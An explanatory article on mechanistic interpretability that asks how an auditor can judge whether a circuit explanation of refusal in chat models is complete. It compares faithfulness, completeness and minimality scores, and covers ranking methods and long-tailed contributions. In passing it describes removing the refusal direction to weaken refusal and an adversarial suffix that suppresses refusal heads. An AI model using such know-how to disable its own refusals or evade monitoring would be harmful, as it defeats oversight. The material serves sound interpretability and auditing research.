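# Judging whether an explanation is complete when a safety behaviour is spread across hundreds of components

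## Refusal as the joint work of many components

In a refusal, a chat model declines a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Developers train models to refuse so that people cannot easily get help with harms such as fraud and violence. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model refuses most of what it should. Because no one writes the refusal rule in code, developers still do not know after training which parts of the model produce refusals.

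*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or to reach another practical goal, such as closer control. Much of this research ends in a list of the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. Such a list can be accurate and still leave out a good deal. This is a serious worry with refusal, because many parts each seem to contribute a little.

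### How a transformer builds its output

Today's chat models are nearly all transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token position it keeps a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token in training. A stack of layers then changes it, and each layer adds to it twice, first from an attention block and then from an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Leaving out some detail, one layer does this to the vector x at position i:

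x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention block consists of heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to every token up to the current one, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP block processes each position separately, passing that position's vector through a set of simple nonlinear units called neurons.

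*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the attention heads in a layer can be treated as fully independent, each adding its own output to the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks. A component's output stays there unless a later component cancels it, and the paper reported hints that some heads and neurons do this.

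After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks the next token, and the computation runs again with that token appended.

A component here means a part of the model that adds its own output to the residual stream, usually a head or an MLP block. GPT-2 small, the old model on which researchers worked out many of these methods, has 144 heads (12 layers of 12). Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32) and 36 MLP blocks. The largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has 6,016 heads.

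Heads may not be the right units. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, so a head identified as contributing to refusal probably has other functions too. Some studies therefore use finer units, while others use whole layers.

### Circuits, and how an ablation tests one

The list is usually called a circuit. In a graph of the model, with components as nodes and the routes between them as edges, a circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition and explains how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads identify the name that occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies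 the remaining name to the output.

A head can be very active on a prompt yet have no influence on the answer, so researchers test a circuit by interfering with it. In an ablation, the experimenter runs the model, overwrites a component's output, lets the later layers recompute, and looks at what changed. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zeros. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, similarly warns that zeros push activations outside their normal range. Researchers can instead insert the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, or its output on one other prompt.

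That other prompt is the corrupted input, and the original is the clean one. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by its saved value, and measures how far the model's output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so components that deal only with those shared features give much the same output on both, and swapping them has little effect. If the corrupted prompt were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would instead find the components that track language.

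The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can find. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hold in *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, that the altered input largely defines the task. For refusal, a natural pair is a harmful request and a harmless one with the same structure, such as "Explain how to break into a house" and "Explain how to move into a house". Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, used up to 120 matched pairs per experiment to study refusal and political censorship. Pairs like these expose components that react to the difference between the two requests, but miss any component that supports refusal while behaving identically on both, for instance one that keeps the model in the role of an assistant.

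The swap can also go in either direction. Putting corrupted values into a clean run ("noising") shows which components the behaviour depends on, while putting clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which ones are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric, using a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising either one breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing from the corrupted run. An experimenter who used only denoising would therefore report the neuron and miss the head.

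The experimenter tests a whole circuit by ablating many components together. In one run, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. In another, they ablate the circuit itself and measure how much of the behaviour disappears.

### Turning refusal into a number

Both runs need an endpoint, the quantity the experimenter measures at the end. In the Mary and John case, it is the difference between two logits. Refusal has no single correct next token, so researchers have had to construct an endpoint for it.

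One solution uses the fact that a given model tends to open its refusals in the same few ways. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collect the tokens that typically begin a refusal, add up their probabilities to get P, and take the log-odds:

refusal score = log( P / (1 − P) )

At P = 0.5 the score is 0, and at P = 0.99 it is about 4.6. The logarithm keeps differences visible near the extremes, where harmful requests usually fall. The score takes little compute because the model does not have to write a response, but it measures only the first token. For the Gemma models, the token that signals refusal is "I", which can also begin a helpful answer.

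The more direct way is to let the model write its reply and then judge the text, though the judgement is not always clear-cut. Arditi and colleagues scored replies twice, once by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and once with a classifier model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and the two scores sometimes disagree. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one model with weakened refusal wrote that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another began with a refusal and then answered the harmful request. Human judges help. In Frank's study, two annotators who did not know which intervention had produced which reply agreed on 194 of 198 labels. But human labels are expensive and the result is coarse. With 33 replies per condition, as in that study, the smallest visible change is one reply, or 3 percentage points. A component that slightly shifts the odds of refusal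 will often not change any reply.

A further endpoint lies inside the model, and it depends on a finding from 2024.

### One direction, many components

Arditi and colleagues averaged chat models' residual stream activations on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones. The resulting vector is the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, removing the part of the stream along this direction reduced refusal of harmful requests. Adding the vector made models refuse even harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal as such.

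Once the refusal direction is known, one can measure how far the residual stream points along it on any prompt. This measure, called the projection endpoint, varies smoothly, so small contributions show up. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) used it for a first pass over components, partly for that reason and partly because garbled output, which can inflate a count of successful jailbreaks, does not affect it. But it measures the model's internal state, and Frank treats internal endpoints as no substitute for generated text, which seems right because the aim is ultimately to learn how the model replies.

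Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals as well as requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Adding any of the directions raised refusal in much the same way, but removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the non-safety requests. An explanation of "refusal" may therefore cover only one type of refusal.

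"A single direction" can sound like "a single mechanism", and here the additive structure of the stream matters. Because the stream is a sum, its projection is a sum too:

projection of the stream = projection of the embedding + projections of all component outputs so far

If the projection on some prompt is 10, five heads might contribute 2 each, or 400 components might contribute 0.025 each. The direction and the total are the same in both cases, so finding the direction is not enough to distinguish them. Deleting one contribution removes 20 percent of the total in the first case and 0.25 percent in the second.

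Measurements suggest that refusal is partly concentrated in some components and partly spread across many others. Siu and colleagues split the refusal direction in four open models into the contributions of whole attention and MLP blocks. The blocks they selected as most important accounted for 50 to 63 percent of the direction, and the rest came from blocks whose individual contributions were too small to be selected. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions, while those of MLP blocks were smaller and more scattered. In one model, two of the selected MLP blocks worked against the refusal direction.

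A full table of direct contributions would not show which components matter, because later components use the outputs of earlier ones. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found a head that supplies under 1 percent of the direct push towards refusal tokens, but ablating it weakened five of the six later heads tested.

### The auditor's problem

An auditor checking a company's safety claims about a model the size of Qwen3-8B might be told that ten attention heads produce refusal. All ten write strongly along the refusal direction, and ablating them lowers the refusal rate. The auditor has to decide whether these heads are the whole mechanism or only its most visible part, and the evidence so far fits both.

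The answer matters first for monitoring. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string appended to a harmful request to get a model to comply. The suffix drew attention away from the request in the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction, and their output along that direction dropped. An alarm on those eight heads would have caught this attack. Whether it would catch an attack that works through other components depends on how much of refusal the eight heads account for. The analysis also covers only one suffix in one small model.

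A developer who wants to edit the model faces the same uncertainty. Suppose the model refuses too many harmless medical questions, and the developer adjusts the ten heads to correct it. If hundreds of other components supply half the signal, the fix may do much less than expected. The developer may then be tempted to adjust the heads more strongly, which could disrupt whatever else they do.

Prediction is probably the hardest of the three. Fine-tuning or compression can unintentionally damage parts of a model, and the auditor would like to know whether refusal survives. Damage to the ten heads will end refusal if it depends on them alone, but may not if other components can take over. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name to the output only after the usual name-copying heads have been ablated, so testing components one at a time can easily miss these backup heads.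 The auditor therefore needs evidence about the other 1,142 heads and the 36 MLP blocks, and some of it has to come from runs in which the ten heads have already been ablated.

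## Scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Most of the tests that researchers now apply to circuits go back to a study of one narrow task. Wang and colleagues had an explanation of how GPT-2 small picks the right name in the Mary and John sentence, and they wanted to know whether they had left anything out. They proposed three criteria (faithfulness, completeness and minimality), which their own circuit only partly met.

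### The indirect-object circuit

Mary, the name that appears only once in the sentence, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

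"Interpretability in the Wild" traces the circuit backwards from the output. Three heads, the "name movers", attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" do the opposite, lowering the score of the name they attend to. Four heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and nine more supply those four with information about which name is repeated. The remaining eight are the backup heads.

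For their ablations, Wang and colleagues used average activations over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar and removes the clue to the right name. They did not treat the MLP blocks as candidates for the circuit, so they tested the 26 heads with all 12 MLP blocks running normally. In a side experiment, ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those blocks together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The circuit scores therefore don't measure how much the MLP blocks contribute to the task.

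### Faithfulness

Let s(X) be the score of the behaviour when only the components in X work normally and the experimenter ablates the rest. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap

| s(model) − s(circuit) |

For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone keeps 87 percent of the model's 3.56.

A circuit can score almost as high as the full model and still leave out a component that matters. Suppose a model with four components scores 10 on a behaviour, and 0 with everything ablated. Components A and B are redundant, so either one gives 6, and both together also give 6. C adds 3 and D adds 1. A researcher who proposes the circuit {A, C} finds that it scores 9 on its own, a gap of only 1. But the circuit omits B, which can fully replace A. The circuit {B, C} would also score 9, so an automated search could return either.

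In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small models. Repeated searches under the same conditions returned circuits with different connections that did the same job.

Wang and colleagues ran into the problem with their own task when they built a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads or the negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred the naive circuit, even though it left out half the heads.

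Agreement on a single prompt is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes how a circuit of ten edges can match the full model on one input by coincidence while computing something quite different on others. Adding correct edges to such a circuit can worsen its match on that input.

### Completeness

Wang and colleagues wanted the circuit to go on behaving like the model after both had suffered the same damage. The experimenter chooses a subset K of the circuit, ablates it in the circuit and in the whole model, and compares the results:

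incompleteness for K = | s(circuit without K) − s(model without K) |

A complete circuit has a small gap for every K. If the circuit is {A, C} and K is {A}, ablating K leaves the circuit with only C, and it scores 3. The model still has B, C and D and scores 10, so the gap is 7. If the researcher adds B to the circuit and ablates A again, the circuit scores 9 and the model 10. The remaining gap of 1 is D's contribution, and no other choice of K makes it larger.

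A full test of completeness covers every subset of a circuit's components, and a circuit with n components has 2ⁿ subsets. An auditor could test all 1,024 subsets of ten heads. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, and each needs two scores averaged over many sentences. Wang and colleagues judged this intractable, and the full test will never be feasible for a circuit of several hundred edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls completeness the closest proxy for whether the circuit and the model run the same algorithm, but also calls it computationally intractable.

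So they sampled K in three ways:

- ten subsets drawn uniformly at random
- whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers
- subsets built greedily, one head at a time, choosing from ten random candidates at each step so as to make the gap as large as possible

The random subsets and the whole classes gave only small gaps, so the circuit looked complete. The greedy search then found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87 percent, by coincidence.) One of these subsets combined two name movers, two induction heads, which continue patterns seen earlier in the text, and a head that attends to the previous token. Wang and colleagues knew from the gaps that the circuit was missing something, but they could not identify it because they could not say what the heads in such a mixture had in common.

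The random subsets may have been too destructive to be useful. A uniformly random K contains about 13 of the 26 heads, and removing that many probably breaks the task in both the circuit and the model, leaving little difference between them to find. The greedy subsets listed in the paper contain only four to seven heads. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, but greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The reliability of a completeness finding therefore depends on how good the search was for a K that would refute it.

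Later users of the test have had to judge how complete a circuit is. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of how models learn from examples to add one to every sum, plotted the circuit's score against the model's for many choices of K. The points followed the line of equality, though most lay slightly off it, and the paper calls its circuit "partially complete".

### Minimality

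A list of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small would pass the completeness test and explain nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore also require that every component v in the circuit makes a difference, at least after the removal of some other components K:

minimality for v and K = | s(circuit without K) − s(circuit without K and v) |

One K with a high score is enough for each v. K is needed because components can be redundant. In the circuit {A, B, C}, removing B alone changes nothing, because A still supplies the 6. Once K = {A} has been removed, also removing B lowers the score from 9 to 3, so B belongs in the circuit. A component doesn't belong if removing it makes no difference for any choice of K.

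Minimality is much easier to establish than completeness, because the researcher needs to find only one suitable K for each component, whereas completeness must hold for every K. In the indirect-object circuit, removing any head changed the score by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference, given the K chosen for that head. Some heads barely met this threshold. For example, removing either of two backup heads moved the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

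Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced the search over K with statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Their minimality test removes one edge at a time from the otherwise intact circuit and compares the effect with that of removing an edge from a random path added for comparison. The indirect-object circuit fails this test. This is compatible with the result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads rather than edges and could choose a K first. Without a K, component B in the example would also look unnecessary, so a researcher who prunes a circuit using such a test may remove the backups that completeness requires.

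### The normalised scores

A gap of 0.46 means little to a reader who does not know that the model scores 3.56. Current work mostly divides by the size of the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, who study refusal and sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter model, define two shares. With s(∅) for the score when everything is ablated, or equivalently when every component carries its value from the corrupted input, they are:

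F = [ s(circuit) − s(∅) ] / [ s(model) − s(∅) ]

N = [ s(model) − s(complement) ] / [ s(model) − s(∅) ]

F is faithfulness as a share of the behaviour, and N is necessity. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if F reaches 85 percent, a threshold they took from earlier work. In the example, {A, C} passes with F = 9/10 = 90 percent. But when the experimenter ablates A and C, B and D still score 7, so N = (10 − 7)/10 = 30 percent. Adding B to the circuit leaves F at 90 percent and raises N to 90 percent, because ablating all three components leaves only D, which scores 1.

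Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure completeness by applying the faithfulness formula to the complement:

completeness fraction = [ s(complement) − s(∅) ] / [ s(model) − s(∅) ]

This is the share of the behaviour that the rest of the model can still produce, so 0 is perfect. It carries the same information as N:

1 − N = [ s(model) − s(∅) − s(model) + s(complement) ] / [ s(model) − s(∅) ] = completeness fraction

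N and the completeness fraction add up to 1 only if they use the same baseline. If one study uses a baseline of 0 and another uses a type of ablation that leaves the model with a score of 2, a complement score of 7 gives N = 30 percent in the first study and a completeness fraction of (7 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.625 in the second. With a shared baseline of 0, the fraction would be 0.7. In practice, the complement's score would usually change with the type of ablation too.

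| Circuit | F | N | Completeness fraction | Largest gap over all K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 90% | 30% | 0.7 | 7 |
| {A, C, D} | 100% | 40% | 0.6 | 6 |
| {A, B, C} | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 1 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A, C, D} has perfect faithfulness, yet the model keeps 60 percent of the behaviour without it.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar result for circuits of 20 neurons on 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Fourteen of the 16 circuits reached an F of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less in only 11 of the 16 cases. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it left much of the probability intact, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways.

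### One word, opposite signs

Papers differ on whether a lower or higher "completeness" score is better, so readers have to check. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the same fraction as Marks and colleagues, so a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. *RelP* (2025) follows the same convention. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, measure how far the output moves when they remove the circuit, so a higher score is better. Bayat Makou and colleagues also give good circuits completeness scores near 1. The circuit {A, C} would score 0.7 where lower is better and 0.3 where higher is better, so a reader who confused the two conventions would take a poor circuit for a fairly good one. Arora and colleagues also use "completeness" in an unrelated sense, for attribution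 scores whose total stays the same from layer to layer.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use "necessity" for a quantity other than N. They take the damage done by ablating a circuit and subtract the damage done by ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types, because removing many parts of a model will hurt it whatever those parts do. They found that ablating circuits of heads and MLP blocks usually did more damage than ablating the random set, but that ablating another task's circuit often did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. With one of their two search methods, the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. A high N can therefore come from components that nearly every task needs. This possibility is a problem when the behaviour is refusal, since a model too damaged to write sentences also does not refuse.

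### Why one big removal is the weaker test

Removing the whole circuit is appealing largely because it takes one ablation and no search. Chen and colleagues also point out that Wang's test can be unreliable when researchers sample too few subsets. But the single removal is only one of the comparisons in the full test. If K is empty, the gap is the difference between the intact model and the circuit, which F measures. If K is the whole circuit, the gap is what the complement can still do, which N measures. F and N therefore cover only two of the 2ⁿ subsets.

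F and N happened to be enough in the example because B works on its own. Suppose instead that B can replace A only while C is working. The circuit {A, C} still scores 9 alone, so F is 90 percent. Ablating A and C now also disables B, which leaves only D's 1 point and raises N to 90 percent. The much better circuit {A, B, C} had the same F and N in the original model. But with K = {A}, C keeps working and B takes over, so the model scores 10 and the circuit scores 3, which is again a gap of 7.

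Such dependence is probably common. A backup head that copies the right name to the output still relies on earlier heads for information about which name is right. Ablating the entire circuit removes that information too, so the backup head lacks the input it needs to copy the right name.

N is also easy to satisfy by itself. Chen and colleagues show this with logic gates. When either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour (an OR gate), the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one of them, but stopping the behaviour requires removing both. When the behaviour needs both components (an AND gate), removing one is enough to stop it, but reproducing it takes both. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues found that ablating it alone reversed the model's preference between the two names, so a circuit containing only that block would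 have a very high N. That circuit could never complete the sentence, because only attention heads move information between positions.

Even testing every subset K of the circuit would not find every omitted component, because the experimenter never ablates the components outside the circuit separately. If one omitted component adds 2 and another subtracts 2, and neither interacts with the circuit, they cancel in every comparison.

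### Scores above 100 percent and below zero

F and N can fall below 0 or exceed 100 percent because some components work against the behaviour. If the original example has a fifth component, E, that subtracts 1, the model scores 9. The circuit {A, C} also scores 9, so F is exactly 100 percent even though B, D and E are missing. Adding B and D improves the explanation and raises F to 10/9, or 111 percent. The complement is then E alone, which scores −1. The completeness fraction is −0.11 and N is 111 percent, both because E works against the behaviour. A circuit containing only E would have negative F and N, since ablating E strengthens the behaviour.

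The indirect-object circuit shows the same effect. It scored 4.07 without its two negative name movers, compared with 3.56 for the whole model. Deleting these two heads, which belong in the circuit, therefore gives an F of 114 percent with 0 as the baseline.

Hanna and Mueller (2024) report a much larger overshoot in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" may be the object of "signed" or the subject of the next clause. For one type of sentence, a circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48. They think the circuit probably left out many features that push the model towards the opposite reading. As they added more features, the score moved unsteadily towards 1, and it came close only when the circuit had many hundreds of features.

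Part of such a figure can also come from how the ratio is averaged. Hanna and Mueller compute the ratio for each prompt and then take the mean, while Arora and colleagues divide one average by another. With the per-prompt method, a few prompts on which the model barely differs from its baseline can dominate the result because their denominators are tiny.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report values above 100 percent without capping them. One of their sycophancy circuits has F = 101.3 percent and N = 87.4 percent. Capping F at 100 percent would make the circuit look exactly faithful and hide a small sign that something outside the circuit counteracts it.

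## How the explained share grows as components are added

The ten heads in the auditor's report probably came from the top of a ranked list. Most automated methods score and rank every component, keep the top k, and measure F with only those k working normally. The researcher chooses both the scoring method and k, and either choice can make the same model look simple or very diffuse.

### Ranking the components

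The most direct way to rank components is to ablate them one at a time and record how far the behaviour drops. This takes one run per component per prompt, so ranking the heads and MLP blocks of Qwen3-8B takes 1,188 runs per prompt. Ranking neurons or edges takes far more.

Ranking by direct effect takes much less compute, because one ordinary run is enough to measure how much each component's output adds to the final token scores. But it leaves out the effects a component has through later components, so the head in Qwen3-8B that Frank found driving several later heads would rank low.

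Researchers working on large models mostly use gradients. The usual method, attribution patching, estimates what an ablation would do without running it. Let M(a) be the score of the behaviour when a component outputs a, and let δ be the change that the experimenter would make to that output:

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = (slope of M at a) × δ

One backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the slopes for all components at once. The estimate is exact if M is a straight line. Suppose instead that M(a) = a² and the output a changes from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

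Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where such errors come from. A natural suspect is the component's own nonlinearity, which some earlier corrections targeted. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the change. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

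correction = ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the example, the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes the estimate correct. The warning score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. Here it is 4/4 = 1, meaning that the error may be as large as the estimate. On one small model, a warning threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

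In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by actual intervention but 27th by attribution patching, so a 20-head circuit chosen by attribution patching would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th. Attribution patching missed no other head in the top 20, but it did worse on recall of facts in Llama-3.1-8B. There, the average error for the five most important components was 53 percent of the range of true effects, and a five-step correction reduced it only to 49 percent. In Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubled the error on the name task. It seems sensible to screen with gradients and then run real ablations on the components near the cut-off.

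### The curve and the threshold

Once the list is sorted, the researcher can plot F against k. The curve must reach 100 percent when k equals the total number of components in the model, so the interesting part is how quickly it rises.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured such curves for the Mary and John task in two versions of GPT-2 small. One had further ordinary training, and the other had the same amount of adversarial training, in which an attacker perturbs the inputs to make the model fail. Both chose the right name more than 99 percent of the time. The components are the 32,491 edges between heads and MLP blocks. The table gives the first circuit size at which F reached each threshold.

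| Threshold for F | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At the 85 percent threshold that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used for refusal, the ordinary model's circuit contains 3 percent of its edges. At 95 percent, it takes up about half the graph. Which model has the larger circuit also depends on the threshold, so results at a single threshold are not enough to compare them. The ordinary model's circuit is the smaller one at 70 percent and the larger one at 90.

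The exact sizes are approximate. Elimadi tested only 16 values of k, so "4,000" means more than 2,000 and at most 4,000. The curves also don't rise steadily. The adversarially trained model reached 97 percent with 2,000 edges but fell to 92 percent with 4,000, so its last entry in the table is less certain than it looks. With one edge, F was about −97 percent in both models. Elimadi suggests that the negative values arise because the ranking used the absolute size of each score, which includes edges that work against the right answer.

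Some benchmarks summarise the whole curve instead of picking a threshold. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two ways to do this, the area under the curve and the area between the curve and 100 percent. Overshooting 100 percent improves the score on the first measure and worsens it on the second. Neither measures how much the intact model depends on the circuit, so *Slaying the Hydra* adds measures of what happens when the circuit is removed. It also gives small circuits more weight. An average over all sizes can also hide the part of the curve a reader cares about. Elimadi's ordinary model had the larger area under its curve, although it needed about eight times as many edges to reach 95 percent.

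### A long tail in the simplest case

A slowly rising curve does not require anything complicated inside the model. Suppose 1,000 components contribute to a behaviour, their effects simply add, and the component at rank r contributes 1/r. The largest contributes 1, the next 1/2, and the last 1/1,000. The total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.485

The first ten add up to about 2.929, so they hold 2.929/7.485, or 39 percent.

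| Components kept | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 224 | 80% |
| 473 | 90% |
| 688 | 95% |

The auditor's ten heads could therefore be the ten largest contributors and still account for well under half of the behaviour. Raising the explained share from 80 to 90 percent takes 249 more components, each supplying less than 0.06 percent of the behaviour. Testing one of them alone would very likely show no effect, although the 776 components ranked below 224th together supply a fifth of the behaviour.

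"Share explained" can refer to three quantities:

- the share of summed attribution, which is the scores of the top k divided by the scores of all components
- the share of behaviour kept, F(k), when only the top k work normally
- the share of behaviour lost, N(k), when the experimenter ablates the top k and leaves the rest alone

In this example, three measures of the explained share are always equal. The top ten components hold 39 percent of the attribution and produce 39 percent of the behaviour on their own, and removing them eliminates 39 percent of the behaviour. Real components interact, so these measures can differ, but papers can treat them as interchangeable because it is so natural to assume that the components' effects add up.

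### What interactions do to the sum

In a variation of the example, the ten largest components work only while the component at rank 500 is running, perhaps because it supplies information they need. Its direct contribution is still 0.03 percent, so a ranking by direct effect leaves it at 500.

The top ten components still hold 39 percent of the attribution, and ablating them still removes 39 percent of the behaviour. But keeping only those ten gives an F of zero, because they rely on the component ranked 500th, which has been ablated. F rises to 52 percent at k = 499, then jumps to 91 percent at k = 500, when that component is included. A ranking by single ablation would have put it first, since ablating it alone removes 39 percent of the behaviour.

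*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) reports an extreme gap of this kind in models that answer questions about images, such as whether one object is left or right of another. In Ministral3-3B, ablating the top 7 of 832 heads in the language part removed more than 90 percent of the effect, but preserving more than half of it required keeping at least the top-ranked 71 percent of all heads. The same ranking could therefore be used to report a circuit of seven heads or one containing most of the model. Stöhr and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across the model but depends strongly on a few heads. Some of the other heads may do general work that any answer would need, such as keeping track of the question.

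Interactions can also make the separate effects add up to too little or too much. For two components i and j, the interaction is

joint effect − effect of i alone − effect of j alone

If two components are redundant and each can supply 6 points, their interaction is 6 points, because ablating either one alone has no effect and ablating both removes all 6. If the behaviour needs both components, ablating either one removes all 6 points, so their separate effects add up to 12, twice the amount to be explained. A list of 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to check, not counting groups of three. Zhang and Wang's correction leaves out these pairwise interactions, and they say that better scores for single components do not determine whether an explanation is complete or minimal.

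To make such checks practical, Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrained models so that a behaviour ran through fewer edges. The method repeatedly cuts the weakest edges and fine-tunes the model to match its original outputs using those that remain. In 48 of the resulting circuits, Senthil Kumar ablated every pair of edges and compared the damage with the sum of the two separate effects. Every circuit had at least one interacting pair, and a typical edge interacted with about seven others. Retraining may have made the edges more dependent on one another, but ordinary circuits of similar accuracy did not look any more like a sum of separate parts. In the median ordinary circuit, removing any single edge lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Accuracy is a coarse measure, so Senthil Kumar allows that these edges may still have smaller effects, or joint ones.

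### Attributions that add up exactly

One of the most detailed recent circuits shows that components' contributions can add up perfectly without coming close to testing the explanation. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain a dozen sentences, with "foo" after the pleasant ones and "bar" after the unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence without a label. The paper measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. At a margin of 1 nat, the model assigns the right label about 2.7 times the probability of the wrong one.

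In Qwen3-4B, "reader" heads attend from the new sentence to the labels of similar examples and copy them. "Brake" heads suppress whichever label came last, which offsets the reader heads' bias toward recent examples. Later "copier" heads turn the reader heads' output into token scores.

Because the residual stream is a sum, Gao and Gao could split the margin into the direct contributions of all heads and MLP blocks. These contributions summed to within 0.05 nats of the model's margin on average. When they swapped the new sentence for one of the opposite class, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the margin, and 46 heads accounted for 80 percent.

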